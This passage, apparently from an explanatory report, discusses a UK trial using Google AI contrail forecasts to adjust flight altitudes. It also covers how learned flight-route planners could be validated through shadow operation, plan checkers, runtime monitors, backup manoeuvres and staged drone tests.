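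A British trial, Operation Blue Skies, will test part of this procedure. Google's AI will forecast where contrails will form over the eastern North Atlantic, and air traffic controllers will direct pilots to change altitude by around 2,000 feet, according to The Week's *Operation Blue Skies*. Controllers will ask hundreds of flights to do this over the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, according to ABC News' *The UK and Google test changes to flight paths* (2026). NATS will order a change only when it is safe and causes no operational difficulty, according to Watson's *Mit KI gegen Erderwärmung*.

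The trial does not use a learned planner to choose each aircraft's route, but it should show whether controllers can handle changes prompted by a program without too much extra work. Imperial College London will independently assess the effects on airlines and the climate, as The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026) reports, and later trials could copy this arrangement.

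For a learned planner, the monitors and plan checker should record whether each route passes before people decide on it. The most important cases are those in which a person rejects a route for safety reasons after the software has passed it. These cases show how safety would suffer if nobody had to approve the routes.

If aircraft revised their routes once every ten flight hours, an operator would collect 30,000 revisions in 300,000 flight hours. If people found no unsafe routes among those the software had approved, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such findings would be 1 in 10,000 revisions, or 1 in 100,000 flight hours, which matches the limit for failures with major effects. People also miss flaws, so the operator should replay the flights with recorded data to look for flaws they missed.

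That record could justify removing the approval only where a crew or backup manoeuvre keeps the worst outcome from being catastrophic. Where the outcome could be catastrophic, the justification would have to come from the design of the monitors and fallbacks.

### Revision under monitors

In the last stage, the aircraft changes its own route while monitors and a backup manoeuvre protect it. The first tests could combine methods that have already worked. A learned planner could fly a drone over an empty range among virtual buildings and storms like NASA's, with a pilot holding a cut-off switch. Engineers could also replace the planner with a program that proposes bad routes, as the VISTA pilot deliberately gave bad commands.

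The tests should force every kind of planner failure, from a missed deadline to a route that keeps changing, and the drone should reach a safe state each time without the pilot's help. If the pilot has to step in, engineers should count it as a monitor failure even if the flight ends well.

Operators could then add real obstacles and longer flights, and later larger aircraft. They would widen the operational design domain only as far as the tests cover. Tests on a drone that can hover give little evidence about an aircraft that must keep moving, so each new type of aircraft needs its own tests of the backup manoeuvre.

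After retraining, the planner would have to return to shadow operation. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about space robots in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, since a robot's behaviour can change whenever developers update a model. The rules in the checker and monitors could stay the same, but the operator would have to measure their miss rate again with the new policy.
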